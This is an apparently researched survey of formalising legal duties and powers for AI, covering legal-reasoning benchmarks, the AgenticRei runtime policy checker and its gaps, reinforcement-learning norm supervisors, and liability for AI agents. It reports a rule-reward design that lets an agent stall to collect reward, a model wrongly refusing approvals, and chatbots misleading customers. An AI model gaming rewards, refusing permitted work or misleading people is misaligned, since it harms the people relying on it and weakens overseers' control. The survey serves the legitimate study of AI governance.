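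In one task, Linda flies business class from Charlotte to Phoenix with four heavy, bulky bags to check. She can check two for free, but a free bag can still incur size and weight charges, and the weight limits depend on which bags are free, so the program has to try every pair. The correct total, including her $186 ticket, is $1,166.

An immigration task is closer to Hohfeld's subject. Someone posts a bond guaranteeing that a foreign national will appear when the authorities ask, but the foreign national doesn't appear. The person who posted the bond argues that this was not a serious breach because the foreign national's original notice lacked a time and place for the hearing. The model has to predict whether the appeals office accepted this argument. In this case, the office rejected it.

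Dou and colleagues tested the models on a small set of hard tasks from each subject. The best scores in their summary are 44.4% on tax sums, by o3 writing Prolog, and 46.6 on housing law, by GPT-4.1 writing Prolog with worked examples in its prompt. The housing score is a macro-F1, which averages a model's scores on questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no". Their full tables contain slightly higher scores of 45.8% on tax sums, by the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, and 46.8 on housing law, by GPT-5.1.

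These scores are low, especially for housing, where tossing a coin would score about 50 if "yes" and "no" were equally common. However, the hard tasks are ones that models had already got wrong. The researchers had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 write two programs each for every task, marked a task as potentially hard if any of the six programs failed, and then reviewed those tasks by hand. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often a model would be wrong about an ordinary question. The hard sets are also small. The tax set has 35 problems, so the margin of error on the 44.4% is about 16 points either way.

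Some of the housing answers may be wrong too. The eight general models scored only 17 to 32 when they answered these questions directly, so they mostly agreed with one another against the key. They may all have been misled in the same way, but at least one published answer is questionable. The key says that eviction cases in Michigan are "first heard in municipal court". The statute supplied with the question also mentions district courts, and describes the municipal court as a proper place to start where no district court operates, so a careful lawyer could answer "usually not". The reference programs can't be used to find wrong answers, because the researchers kept only programs whose output matched the key.

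When GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed a task on every attempt, the type of error depended on the subject. In housing law, more than 90% of these failures came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations without worked examples, about half came from wrong facts, such as an incorrect filing status. For baggage fees, most came from arithmetic errors. None of these categories covers misidentifying the person to whom a duty is owed, and most of the tasks would not reveal that mistake because the answer is only a number or a "yes".

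### Looking up the rules

People who work with tax law don't read all of it before each question. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, let models work in a similar way. They put the statute in a file, and the model could search it, read parts of it and run calculations before answering. With the more elaborate of two main set-ups, these were the results on the 35 hard tax sums:

| Model | Whole statute in the prompt | Looking up the statute |
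|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 52.8% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.3% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.3% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.0% | 11.4% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that looking things up helps frontier models and harms open ones. Their results don't quite fit this, since the largest Qwen model is open and has the best score in the table. Model size seems a better explanation, at least for tax. On baggage fees, every open model, including the largest Qwen, fell to 5% or less when looking things up. Some of the losses may also come from the ten-minute limit on each task, because open models ran out of time in about a quarter of their attempts.

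The gains are hard to measure precisely. When it answered directly, GPT-5.1 got 15.9% of the hard tax sums right in the April study and 54.3% in the June study. That difference is larger than any gain from looking up the statute, and neither paper explains it. The June study also ran both GPT models with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

Nobody seems to have published DeonticBench scores for the models of late 2026, but they would probably be much higher. GPT-6 turned tax forms into almost faultless code on its first attempt, although forms are easier than statutes. The 44.4% score from early 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what a designer could expect now.

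### When a solver helps

Several studies used the same collection of tax problems, called SARA, to test whether models do better with a solver. How much the model has to write matters a great deal. The main comparison in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) required models to translate both the statute and the facts into Prolog. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) gave models rules that people had already coded, so they only had to translate the facts.

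| Study | What the model wrote | Where Prolog helped | Where it hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurayj and colleagues | Rules and facts | o3's tax sums, from 56% to 75% | GPT-5's tax sums, from 76% to 53% |
| Kordjamshidi and colleagues | Facts only | GPT-4o's tax sums, from 10% to 82% | Gemini 3 Pro's yes-or-no answers, from 95% to 87% |
| Dou and colleagues, with worked examples | Rules and facts | o3's baggage fees, from 38% to 91% | o3's yes-or-no tax answers, from a macro-F1 of 59.5 to 29.5 |

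Prolog mostly improved results on calculations and worsened them on yes-or-no questions. The last row exaggerates the harm, because the researchers picked the hard tasks by looking for Prolog programs that failed. But Kordjamshidi and colleagues found the same pattern on the full collection, where all 12 models did worse on yes-or-no questions when they used Prolog.

A program can also fail visibly, by crashing or running too long. Jurayj and colleagues counted these failures as refusals to answer, so GPT-5 gave only 13 wrong answers out of 100 when it wrote Prolog, compared with 24 when it answered directly. They then estimated what each method would cost a taxpayer, counting overpaid tax, penalties for large underpayments, and $270 for each refusal. GPT-5's direct answers cost about $299 per return and its programs about $123, even though the programs were right less often. Someone who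 can hand the difficult cases to an accountant might therefore prefer the programs.

However, GPT-5 got much of this benefit without a logic program when the researchers asked it for each answer twice and accepted only answers that matched. It then gave 73 right answers, nine wrong answers and 18 refusals, so it was right more often and wrong less often than the Prolog programs. The estimated cost was still higher, at about $219, because a few of the remaining errors were large, but the margin of error is bigger than the estimate.

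The best argument for a solver is that it stays accurate when the rules change. Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the numbers in both the statute and the cases. On yes-or-no questions that involve sums, GPT-5's direct answers fell from 98% correct to 73%, while its answers through Prolog stayed at 95%. Memorization may explain part of the fall. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Pro nearly always picked out the original wording of a SARA problem from close paraphrases, which suggests that the problems were in its training data.

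This comparison favours Prolog in two ways. The new false statements were off by only 1% to 5%, so rough arithmetic that was good enough for an original question might fail on a new one. The researchers also calculated the correct answers with the same coded rules they gave to the solver. The result is good evidence that a model can feed facts into correct rules that somebody has already written.

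Rules whose exceptions have their own exceptions raise a similar issue. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. It wrongly refused approval in the other seven, and answered each of them wrongly in all ten repeat trials. A prompt designed to fix this reduced the wrong refusals to four but added 20 wrong approvals.

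By April, most of these failures had disappeared, although the model had the same name and version. The rule engine's perfect score is not very informative, because Simpson and his colleagues published the study through Aethis, the company that makes the engine, and the engine ran the same formal rules that the answer key came from. The change between March and April is more interesting. A company that tests a model one month can't assume it will behave the same way the next, whereas a stored program changes only when somebody edits it.

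In a halfway option, a language model carries out each step of a program itself. *Imprompt* (2026) applied this to SARA's yes-or-no questions and raised accuracy from 52.9% to 59.1%. The models it used started out barely better than guessing, so this is weak evidence about stronger ones.

If a policy is short enough to read in a minute, a good current model probably doesn't need a formal version to work out who must do what. A formal version is more useful for calculations, for rules that change often, and for cases where the answer must be the same every time.

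### Almost nothing on powers and immunities

*A Hohfeldian Knowledge Base for LLM-Assisted Legal Information Retrieval* (2025) is the study that comes closest to using Hohfeld's full scheme. It covers the treaties on marine genetic resources, which overlap, so it is often unclear which obligations apply in a given situation. The researchers arranged the treaty rules in a table based on Hohfeld's positions and wrote 15 questions about particular situations, with answers from experts. For each question, four language models had to find the table rows containing the relevant rules.

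Sorting the rules this way helped the models avoid false positives (irrelevant rows). Even so, their precision (the share of chosen rows that were relevant) was modest, and their recall (the share of relevant rows that they found) was middling. Low recall is the worse problem for someone planning an expedition, because a missing row may contain a duty that nobody then performs, while an irrelevant one only wastes a few minutes. The study used only 15 questions, so it gives little indication of how large either problem is.

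Finding a rule about a power is also easier than working out what happens when someone uses that power, and no study here directly tests whether models can do the harder task. DeonticBench's Michigan question concerns a court's power to hear a case, but a model only has to check whether the statute mentions the court. In an item from the theorem-prover study by Farjami and colleagues, a patient with a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. The item depends on whether he is competent to refuse, which a Hohfeldian might treat as a question about his powers, but the reference explanation instead weighs the reasons for and against treating him.

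The best evidence on powers is still the office experiment with Alice's booking. The two Whiteacre cases, the owner's sale in breach of her promise and the neighbour's void deed, would make a more general test. The model would be asked who owns the field afterwards and who has wronged whom. If it confused permission with power, it would probably treat the sale as void or the deed as valid.

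## Can formal duties and powers govern what an AI agent does?

An AI agent can restate a rule correctly and then break it, so some designers have a separate program check each action before it happens. This program has to work out whether a rule applies to an action described in different terms. For example, a company's rule might forbid anyone to export regulated data, but the agent's action is a tool call (a request to another program) such as `send_file(patients.csv, partner)`, which doesn't contain the words "export" or "regulated".

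Constitutive norms, which define what counts as what, can connect a ban on exporting regulated data to a call that sends a file. The program needs at least two here: sending a file to an outside address counts as exporting it, and a file of patient records counts as regulated data. If either is missing or wrong, the ban may not apply to the call, even if the ban itself is sound.

### Checking each action before it happens

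*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a prototype that uses a program outside the language model to check whether an agent's actions follow the rules. A model may misread the rules in its prompt or follow only some of them, whereas this program always returns the same output for the same input. The prototype uses Rei, an older policy language with permissions, prohibitions, obligations, and dispensations, which release an agent from obligations.

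Each action goes through three steps:

1. **Extract.** The program intercepts a tool call, or a message to another agent, and turns it into a triple of subject, action and resource, such as (agent, install, server-12). It also collects any credentials that come with the request and discards those from issuers the policy doesn't trust.
2. **Evaluate.** A reasoning engine compares the triple with the rules. It permits the action, prohibits it, or refuses it by default because no rule permits it. An internal error or a timeout also leads to a refusal. If a permission comes with an obligation, the engine returns that too.
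3. **Apply.** If the engine permits the action, the tool runs and the agent receives the text of any obligation along with the result. Otherwise the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives a message about the policy violation.

The program also logs the rule that decided the matter and a fingerprint of the policy version, so an auditor can find out later which rules were in force.

In one example, agents may install software on the company's managed computers, but must then notify the chief information security officer. Suppose an agent asks to install a database on server-12, a managed computer. The engine permits this, the tool installs the database, and the agent receives the result with an instruction to notify the officer. Another component records the obligation with a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it.

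The duty to notify the officer is a directed duty in Hohfeld's sense, because Rei's `obligedTo` slot names him, but the example does not give him a power to waive the notice. In Rei, a dispensation removes a duty when certain facts hold. For example, a bank customer's exempt status removes the duty to report a payment. To let the officer opt out of notices about routine updates, a designer would have to represent his consent as such a fact, perhaps by having him issue a credential.

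In a second example, the company forbids all agents to export regulated datasets, but a higher-priority rule permits the export if an agent presents a credential from the compliance authority named in the policy. An agent with no credential, or one from another issuer, still cannot export the data. In Hohfeld's terms, the compliance authority has a power, because it changes what the agent may do by issuing the credential. The code contains only a condition about credentials, so a reader has to infer the power, as with the minister's power in the British Nationality Act program.

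Rei can also apply a rule to whole classes of things. If the company forbids agents to read protected health information, and its vocabulary lists treatment plans as a kind of health information, the ban covers treatment plans without a separate rule. When the company starts keeping a new type of record, someone only has to put it in the right class.

The longest example shows how easily someone encoding rules can leave something out. It forbids a payments agent from making high-value payments on its own but permits payments with treasury approval. That permission carries a duty to file a report with a US financial regulator. The printed rules contain no permission for ordinary payments, and the engine refuses anything that no rule permits. The agent therefore could not pay a $20 bill without treasury approval, unless another policy allowed it. If the treasury did approve the bill, the agent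 would have to report it to the regulator, because the permission isn't limited to large payments. The engine would apply the rules as written, even though they don't match the paper's description of them.

### A ban can stop an act, but a duty cannot cause one

AgenticRei can enforce a ban because the agent has to request a tool before using it, and the program can intercept that request. It can't enforce a duty this way, because an agent that forgets to notify the security officer makes no tool call to intercept. Joshi and colleagues therefore distinguish between issuing an obligation, which the program always does when the relevant permission applies, and fulfilling it, which depends on the agent. They rely on deadlines and later audits for fulfilment, as companies and legal systems usually do.

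A deadline is useful only if the program can check whether the agent has met it. Joshi and colleagues propose that the officer's system send back a signed receipt, which the program would store beside the obligation. They have not built this yet. The receipt would show only that a notice arrived, and the notice might name the wrong server.

Designers can sometimes avoid relying on the agent. If the notice can come before the installation, they can replace the duty with a ban on installing anything until the receipt exists. However, an urgent security update would then have to wait whenever the officer's system was down. Designers could also have the program, rather than the agent, send the notice, and Joshi and colleagues are working on automating obligations where possible. Neither solution would help much with a duty that requires judgment, such as finding Alice a suitable room after her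 booking has fallen through.

In preliminary measurements on one machine, each decision took under 10 milliseconds, and the engine itself took less than one. This is good evidence that checking every action need not noticeably slow an agent, at least with a small set of rules. Joshi and colleagues did not measure how often the program extracts the right triple, or how often agents fulfil the obligations they receive. They only simulated the credential checks, matching the issuer's name without verifying a signature, and have not yet connected the prototype to the software that companies use to run agents.

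### The broker who can still sell

AgenticRei decides about one action at a time, but some faults appear only when actions happen in a particular order. In *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026) look for such faults before a system starts work. Their example is loosely based on a dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection that its owner had left with a shop to sell.

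An owner leaves goods with a broker, who has a power under their contract to sell them. The owner can instruct the broker to sell, which creates a duty to do so, or can terminate the arrangement. If the broker becomes insolvent, a creditor may seize the goods. (Real consignment law may well protect the owner here, but Marino and colleagues set that aside for simplicity.)

The model keeps two records. One is a Petri net, whose tokens show what is physically possible, for instance that the goods are in the shop and the broker's mandate is active. The other lists everyone's current powers and duties. Each act changes this list according to fixed rules:

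| Act | Positions that begin | Positions that end |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the contract | Owner's powers to instruct and to terminate, broker's power to sell, creditor's power to start bankruptcy | None |
| Owner instructs | Broker's duty to sell | Owner's power to instruct |
| Broker sells | None | Broker's duty to sell |
| Owner terminates | None | Broker's power to sell, owner's power to terminate |
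| Creditor starts bankruptcy | Creditor's power to seize | Broker's power to sell, creditor's power to start bankruptcy |
| Creditor seizes | None | Creditor's power to seize |

Each line looks sensible, but some sequences end badly:

- The owner instructs the broker, and the creditor then starts bankruptcy. The broker loses the power to sell. But the goods are still in the shop and the token for his mandate is still in place, so he remains able to sell them.
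- The creditor goes on to seize the goods. The broker still has a duty to sell them, because only a sale ends that duty.
- The owner instructs the broker, who sells the goods. He keeps his power to sell them although they are gone.

Marino and colleagues define two checks that find these states. The first, **operational groundedness**, requires every current power or duty to cover at least one act that its holder can perform, now or later. The second, **formal institutional legitimacy**, requires anyone who can perform an act now to currently have a power that covers it. The bankrupt broker who can still sell fails the legitimacy check. The leftover duty and the leftover power fail the groundedness check.

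The table contains other problems of this kind. If the owner terminates the contract after giving the instruction, the broker still has a duty to sell but can no longer do so. After a bankruptcy, he has a duty to sell but no power to sell. The legitimacy check flags the bankruptcy case, but only because he is still able to sell. Neither check compares duties with powers, so a designer would have to notice that mismatch unaided.

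The checks also show whether the designer needs to change the process or the rules. If the broker can still sell the goods after his power to sell has ended, the designer has to change the process, because ending the power in the records doesn't take the goods out of his shop. If the broker were an AI agent, this could mean withdrawing its access to the sales tool as soon as the bankruptcy began. If a duty or power remains when it should have ended, the designer has to change the rules, for example by ending the duty to sell when the creditor seizes the goods.

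A designer could also pass the legitimacy check by giving the broker his power back. Marino and colleagues reject this unless there is an independent reason to restore the power, because doing so would authorise what may be a design fault. They also require a repaired system to leave every intended outcome possible, because a system in which nobody can do anything passes both checks. In their repair, selling, terminating and starting bankruptcy each remove the mandate token, the contract's initial powers and the duty to sell. The owner can still end up with a sale or a termination, and the creditor can still seize the goods.

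This model treats powers more carefully than most of the norm languages do, but it leaves out much that matters in Hohfeld's scheme. It does not determine whether a buyer would own the goods if the broker had no power to sell them. It has duties to act but none to refrain, so the owner of Whiteacre, who could sell her field but had promised not to, would pass both checks if she sold it. It also records only the holder of each duty, so it doesn't show that the broker owes the sale to the owner of the goods. Marino and colleagues worked through the example by hand and left efficient checking of larger systems to later work.

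### Removing forbidden moves

Some agents learn from rewards instead of reading rules. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and gradually learns which actions bring the highest total. In *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, Sileno and Zurek (2026) suggest a simple way to combine such an agent with norms. The norms determine which actions are acceptable, and the agent picks the acceptable action that best serves its goal. If no action is acceptable, the norms conflict and something else has to settle the choice.

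A group at the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien) has tested this idea and several alternatives, mostly on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze, eating food pellets and avoiding ghosts. Eating a "power pellet" makes the ghosts scared for a while, and the player can then eat them for 200 points each. The researchers forbid the agent playing the game to eat ghosts, a norm that conflicts with getting a high score.

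Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, placed a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic between the game and a trained agent. The agent can move North, South, East or West, or Stop. Since none of these moves is defined as eating, the researchers added constitutive norms that specify when a move counts as eating a ghost. Moving north does, for example, if the ghost is scared and close enough to be in the square to the north. Before each turn, the prover removes the moves that would violate the ban on eating ghosts, and the agent chooses from the rest. If every move would break a norm, the program scores each move by the number of norms it follows minus the number it breaks, and the agent chooses from those with the highest score.

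Over 100 games, an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts ate an average of 1.7 per game without the supervisor and none with it. Its average score fell from about 1,504 to 1,212, a reasonable drop given that the maximum score without eating ghosts is 1,370. It also won slightly more games with the supervisor.

When the researchers protected only the blue ghost, the agent still ate it in roughly one game in 100. In one type of case, Pac-Man reached a power pellet and the ghost in the same move. The ghost was not yet scared when the prover checked, so the move did not count as eating it. The researchers found the problem in the program's log and added a norm against entering a few risky places. The agent then committed no violations in another 100 games. They compare the original fault to someone doing wrong because he cannot recognise that the act is wrong.

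### Learning to avoid them

Removing forbidden moves at the last moment can make an agent inefficient. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a self-driving car that discovers a private road only when it arrives there. It has to turn back, though it could have planned another route from the start. He therefore also used the theorem prover during training, where the agent received a penalty whenever it made a forbidden move. These are the results from 1,000 games in a very small maze with one ghost:

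| Method | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Penalties during training | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Removing forbidden moves | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Penalties alone eliminated only about five-sixths of the violations. Removing moves eliminated all of them but made the agent play very badly, which had not happened in the larger maze. With both methods, the agent won the most games, had the highest average score, and ate only one ghost in the 1,000 games, so a designer who can retrain an agent has good reason to use both.

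This method could give an agent that had broken a duty the same penalty for making amends as for doing nothing. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) extends the method to such cases by counting violations. The group has also developed a method that needs no theorem prover during training. It gives each norm its own penalty and a small program that tracks whether a violation has occurred. The group calls these "normative restraining bolts", after a device that keeps robots obedient in Star Wars.

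Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) show in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* that rewarding an agent for obeying a rule, rather than penalising it for violations, can give it a reason to stall. In their example, a merchant collects wood and ore to sell at a market, and must not take wood from trees. If it gets a reward at every step in which it doesn't break this rule, it could stay in an area full of bandits, trying and failing to escape, and collect the reward again and again. When each step's delay makes a reward worth 10% less, the reward has to be above about 103 points to stop the merchant taking wood from trees but below about 60 to make it move on to the market, so no reward does both. With a penalty for taking the wood instead, the merchant gains nothing by waiting.

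Separate penalties also work for a kind of case that standard deontic logic cannot handle. The merchant should stay out of dangerous areas, but if bandits attack it in one, it should hand over its goods. The researchers set a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for not handing over the goods. When the merchant could not avoid the first dangerous area, it went in and gave up its goods. The original duty still applied after the breach, so the merchant took a route around the second area. The researchers represented exceptions by adding a reward that cancels the penalty, so a merchant with no wood can take some without losing points.

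### Choosing the size of a penalty

In that study the researchers set the penalties by trial and error. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, instead rank the norms and let an algorithm calculate the penalties. They prove that the best strategy under these penalties minimises violations of the top norm, then of each lower norm as far as the norms above it allow. In one test, reaching the market before sunset ranked above avoiding danger. The merchant crossed one dangerous area to get there in time but avoided another that would have brought more goods.

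The algorithm gave the higher-ranked norm a penalty of 15.5 and the lower-ranked one 57.5, presumably because a smaller penalty was enough to get the merchant to the market, where it earns its rewards. An auditor who looked only at the penalties would therefore get the ranking backwards. Even for these two norms on a small map, the calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

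A strict ranking of norms can stop an agent from acting when every useful action carries some risk. If avoiding collisions always comes first, a self-driving car will stay in the garage, because any trip has some chance of a collision. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) therefore accept slightly more violations of an important norm if this prevents many violations of a lesser one. They search for suitable penalties by training agents with different penalty values and comparing the results, which also makes the method practical for neural networks and larger mazes.

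Agents trained with only a ban on eating ghosts ate fewer than 0.01 per game, compared with more than 3.6 for agents trained without norms. The next test added a conflicting duty to eat one ghost before the score reached 100, and ranked it above the ban. The better of two learning algorithms broke this duty in about 4% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the one required. The other algorithm, using penalties tuned for the first, broke the duty in 41% of games and won only 18% of its games. The same norms and penalties can therefore produce very different behaviour, so each trained agent has to be tested.

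*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) builds obligations into the procedure by which a learning agent improves its strategy. It starts from a logic of "seeing to it that" for agents that act under uncertainty. The method does not yet deal with conflicting norms.

These experiments are good evidence that an agent can learn to respect bans, deadlines, exceptions and duties that follow a breach. But they include nothing like a claim-right. Pac-Man's duty not to eat ghosts isn't owed to the ghosts, and no ghost could release him from it. The experiments also all used small games, where it was easy to write the rules about what counts as what.

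### Somebody has to classify the action

The games supply information that a real agent would often lack. In their 2026 study, Neufeld and colleagues assume that every state of the game is correctly labelled, for example with whether Pac-Man has just eaten a blue ghost. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for many real problems, and suggest that other software, such as a program that recognises objects in images, could provide the labels.

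An office agent's action is easy to classify when the tool does only one thing, as `install` does, but a call to `send_message` could be almost any kind of act. An agent that writes "Fine, we'll take 40 chairs at that price" to a vendor may have accepted an offer and bound its principal to pay, while one that writes "Thanks, I'll ask" has not. Both messages might be represented by the triple (agent, send, message), in which case a system enforcing a ban on accepting offers above $1,000 could not distinguish them. eFLINT's designers call this classification step qualification, and they leave it to people.

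A triple can also leave out the most important party, the person making the request. When someone asks the office assistant to cancel Alice's booking, the triple is (assistant, cancel, booking) whether the request came from Alice or from a colleague. To respect Alice's power to waive, the designer would have to pass along the requester's identity, perhaps as a credential, and write a rule that compares it with the name on the booking.

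A language model could do the classifying and would probably recognise most acceptances. But the decision would again depend partly on a model's judgment, which Joshi and colleagues wanted to avoid. A designer can reduce the problem by giving the agent a separate tool for accepting offers, although an ordinary message might still legally count as an acceptance.

AgenticRei's design ensures that a prohibited action does not run, provided the action reaches the engine under the right description and the rules are correct. This guarantee is stronger than any a prompt can provide, and it holds until somebody edits the rules. For an obligation, the design ensures only that there is a record and a deadline. A trained agent without a filter provides even weaker assurance, only a low rate of violations in situations like those in its tests.

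Refusing by default stops the agent when the engine has no description that fits a permission, but not when a wrong description fits one. For example, if someone has misfiled a treatment plan as a public document, an agent that may read public documents can read it. Designers who cannot rule out such mistakes could send uncertain cases to a person, at least for actions that are hard to undo.

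## Who holds the duty when the actor is an AI system?

The programs described so far usually make the software the bearer of the duty. AgenticRei gives the agent the obligation to notify the security officer, and the promise to Alice became Duty(assistant, Alice, book-room). A lawyer would object that the assistant can't owe Alice anything, because only legal persons, meaning humans and organisations such as companies, have legal duties. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter. When an object causes harm, courts look for a responsible person, such as the manufacturer of a faulty machine or the owner of a dog. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), an AI system therefore has no rights, duties or direct liability under current law.

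Suppose a shop sells second-hand electric bicycles through an AI agent that another company developed. The agent tells a customer, Priya, that a bicycle has a new battery. The battery is four years old, and the agent had read the stock list that gives its age. Priya pays $1,200. Let p stand for Priya and False for her receiving a false statement about the battery. The duty is:

- O(x→p) not E(x, False)

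The formula means that x owes Priya a duty not to cause her to receive a false statement. Its form is the same whoever x is, but the choice of x affects whom she can sue and what she can recover.

### The shop or the developer

Today x would normally be the shop. But the agent wrote the message, so the encoder also needs a constitutive norm under which the agent's statements count as the shop's. Otherwise the shop could reply that it told Priya nothing. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

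The encoder could instead move the "not" and write O(s→p) E(s, not False), where s is the shop. The shop would then have to ensure that Priya receives no false statement, and would breach that duty whenever the agent misled her, however careful the shop had been. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues list strict and milder duties that lawmakers could choose from. One of the milder duties requires a developer to take reasonable care that its agents follow the law. A developer could fulfil that duty even if its agent misled Priya.

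Priya can sue whichever company owed her the duty and claim damages. If she justifiably relied on a material misrepresentation, she can also cancel the contract, which is a power in Hohfeld's sense. She can waive what the shop owes her, but the developer's duty is a separate relation, so a program shouldn't delete both entries when she settles with the shop. If a regulator can fine the shop whether or not anyone was harmed, Priya can't waive the fine.

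Making companies responsible for an AI agent works less well when the agent behaves much worse than anyone intended. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that it may be unjust to hold a principal fully responsible when its agent uses criminal means to carry out an innocent instruction. Insurance can also weaken the incentive to be careful. An insured company has reason to improve its agent only if the insurer prices the risk accurately or helps to reduce it, and insurers seem not to have managed this in cybersecurity.

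Some agents may have no identifiable owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that ties every obligation to a legal person and excludes agents whose ownership is unclear. If a registered agent loses contact with its principal, its credential expires and other systems stop dealing with it. This would prevent new sales, but it wouldn't get Priya a refund for her earlier purchase.

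### Acting as if it had the duty

A developer can design an AI agent to act as if it held a duty itself, without any change in the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that follow the rules that would apply to them if they were human, whether or not those rules actually do. For example, a system might make no fraudulent claims when it markets a product. California's law on frontier AI similarly refers to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.

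On this approach, the formula O(a→p) not E(a, False), where a is the agent, specifies how the agent should behave. It gives Priya no new claim, so she would sue the shop as before. Under Markovich's definition, which ties a duty to what the courts will enforce, the agent has no legal duty. If the agent misleads someone, the developer can retrain it or the shop can withdraw it. Waiver also has a more limited meaning. If Priya asks for an invented sales pitch as a joke, her permission changes what the agent should write, but a court would decide separately whether her permission affects her claim against the shop.

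This is probably the best way to read the agent's obligations in AgenticRei and the office experiment. But the encoder still has to choose how to apply "as if it were human". For example, a human seller who never opened the stock list might have made an honest mistake, but the agent had the battery's age in its input. Kolt and colleagues warn that concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems. They also list places whose law might apply, including where the servers are, where the developer or user is, and where the people affected live.

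### Duties without rights

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues would go further and have the law impose real duties on AI agents. The law would have to attribute actions to such an agent, which they call a "legal actor", but would not have to give it any rights. They point out that rights and duties already do not always go together, since young children have rights but fewer duties than adults. They say that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. An AI agent that can reason about a law and adjust its behaviour resembles that knife.

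They also argue that there would be a gap if agents had no duties. A human seller has a duty to be honest with Priya. If the shop replaced the seller with software, the shop would still have its duties, but the software talking to her would have none.

Many legal duties depend on a state of mind, which makes them hard to apply to software. *Law-Following AI* gives the example of a business offence that involves making a false or misleading statement to obtain property. The speaker must know that the statement is false or be reckless about it. One suggestion is that an agent "knows" whatever was in its input, so the bicycle agent knew the battery's age. Another is to create a separate offence for AI agents, which the article writes with an asterisk as "deceptive business practice*". An agent would commit it by making a false statement when a reasonable person with the same information and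 abilities would have expected harm to result. Either rule would cover Priya's case without requiring a decision on whether software has a mind.

However, the proposed sanctions mostly fall on people and companies. Developers or deployers could owe damages or fines, and in high-stakes settings a regulator could refuse to let an agent operate until tests show that it follows the law. If the agent breached its duty, Priya would have a claim, and the courts would make the shop or the developer pay. This doesn't fit Markovich's definition, in which the party with the duty also has to compensate. An encoder would need one entry for who must not mislead Priya and another for who is liable if she is misled.

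Some participants in the 2025 workshop feared that the proposal would draw attention away from developers. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues had already replied that developers and users would keep their own obligation to ensure that their agents follow the law. That answers the objection only if lawmakers impose duties on the agents and also on the people who develop and use them. Other participants thought that duties without any rights would be unworkable, because a fair hearing might require a right to counsel, a right of appeal and some defences. According to the workshop report, agents would indeed need some rights, but could probably still have far fewer than most legal persons.

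Hohfeld's terms make the second objection more precise. An agent that can have duties has a liberty wherever it has no duty, so it cannot be entirely without "rights" in the loose sense. A right of appeal is mainly a power. The proposal withholds claim-rights, and perhaps immunities. There may also be a precedent in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies them as an analogue for legal actors.

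### Making the system a legal person

Most legal systems recognise two kinds of legal person, as *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) explains. Natural persons are human beings, and juridical persons are entities, such as companies, that the law gives certain rights and duties. If the bicycle agent became a juridical person, it could own money and make contracts, and Priya could sue it directly.

Argentina's government has sent Congress a bill for "non-human corporations" that AI agents would run. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that such a corporation could sign contracts, hold assets and operate without human shareholders. Even its most autonomous form would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. These requirements may not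 help a customer who buys a bicycle from the corporation a year after it is formed. ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reports that experts warn the bill would turn the country into a laboratory of "artificial impunity".

A right to sue is worth little if the defendant has no money. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises Claudio Zucca's economic version of this argument. New AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide a business among many of them, each with very little capital. If the entity that sold Priya the bicycle had $300, she could win a judgment for $1,200 and still lose $900. Many entities may also run on the same model, so one defect could cause them all to mislead their customers at once. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) recounts an objection by Joanna Bryson and two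 co-authors, who call a related danger "responsibility laundering", in which people use an AI system to shield themselves from responsibility. Lawmakers could require more capital or insurance, but Zucca argues that a minimum capital requirement for each entity becomes less effective when owners can keep splitting entities.

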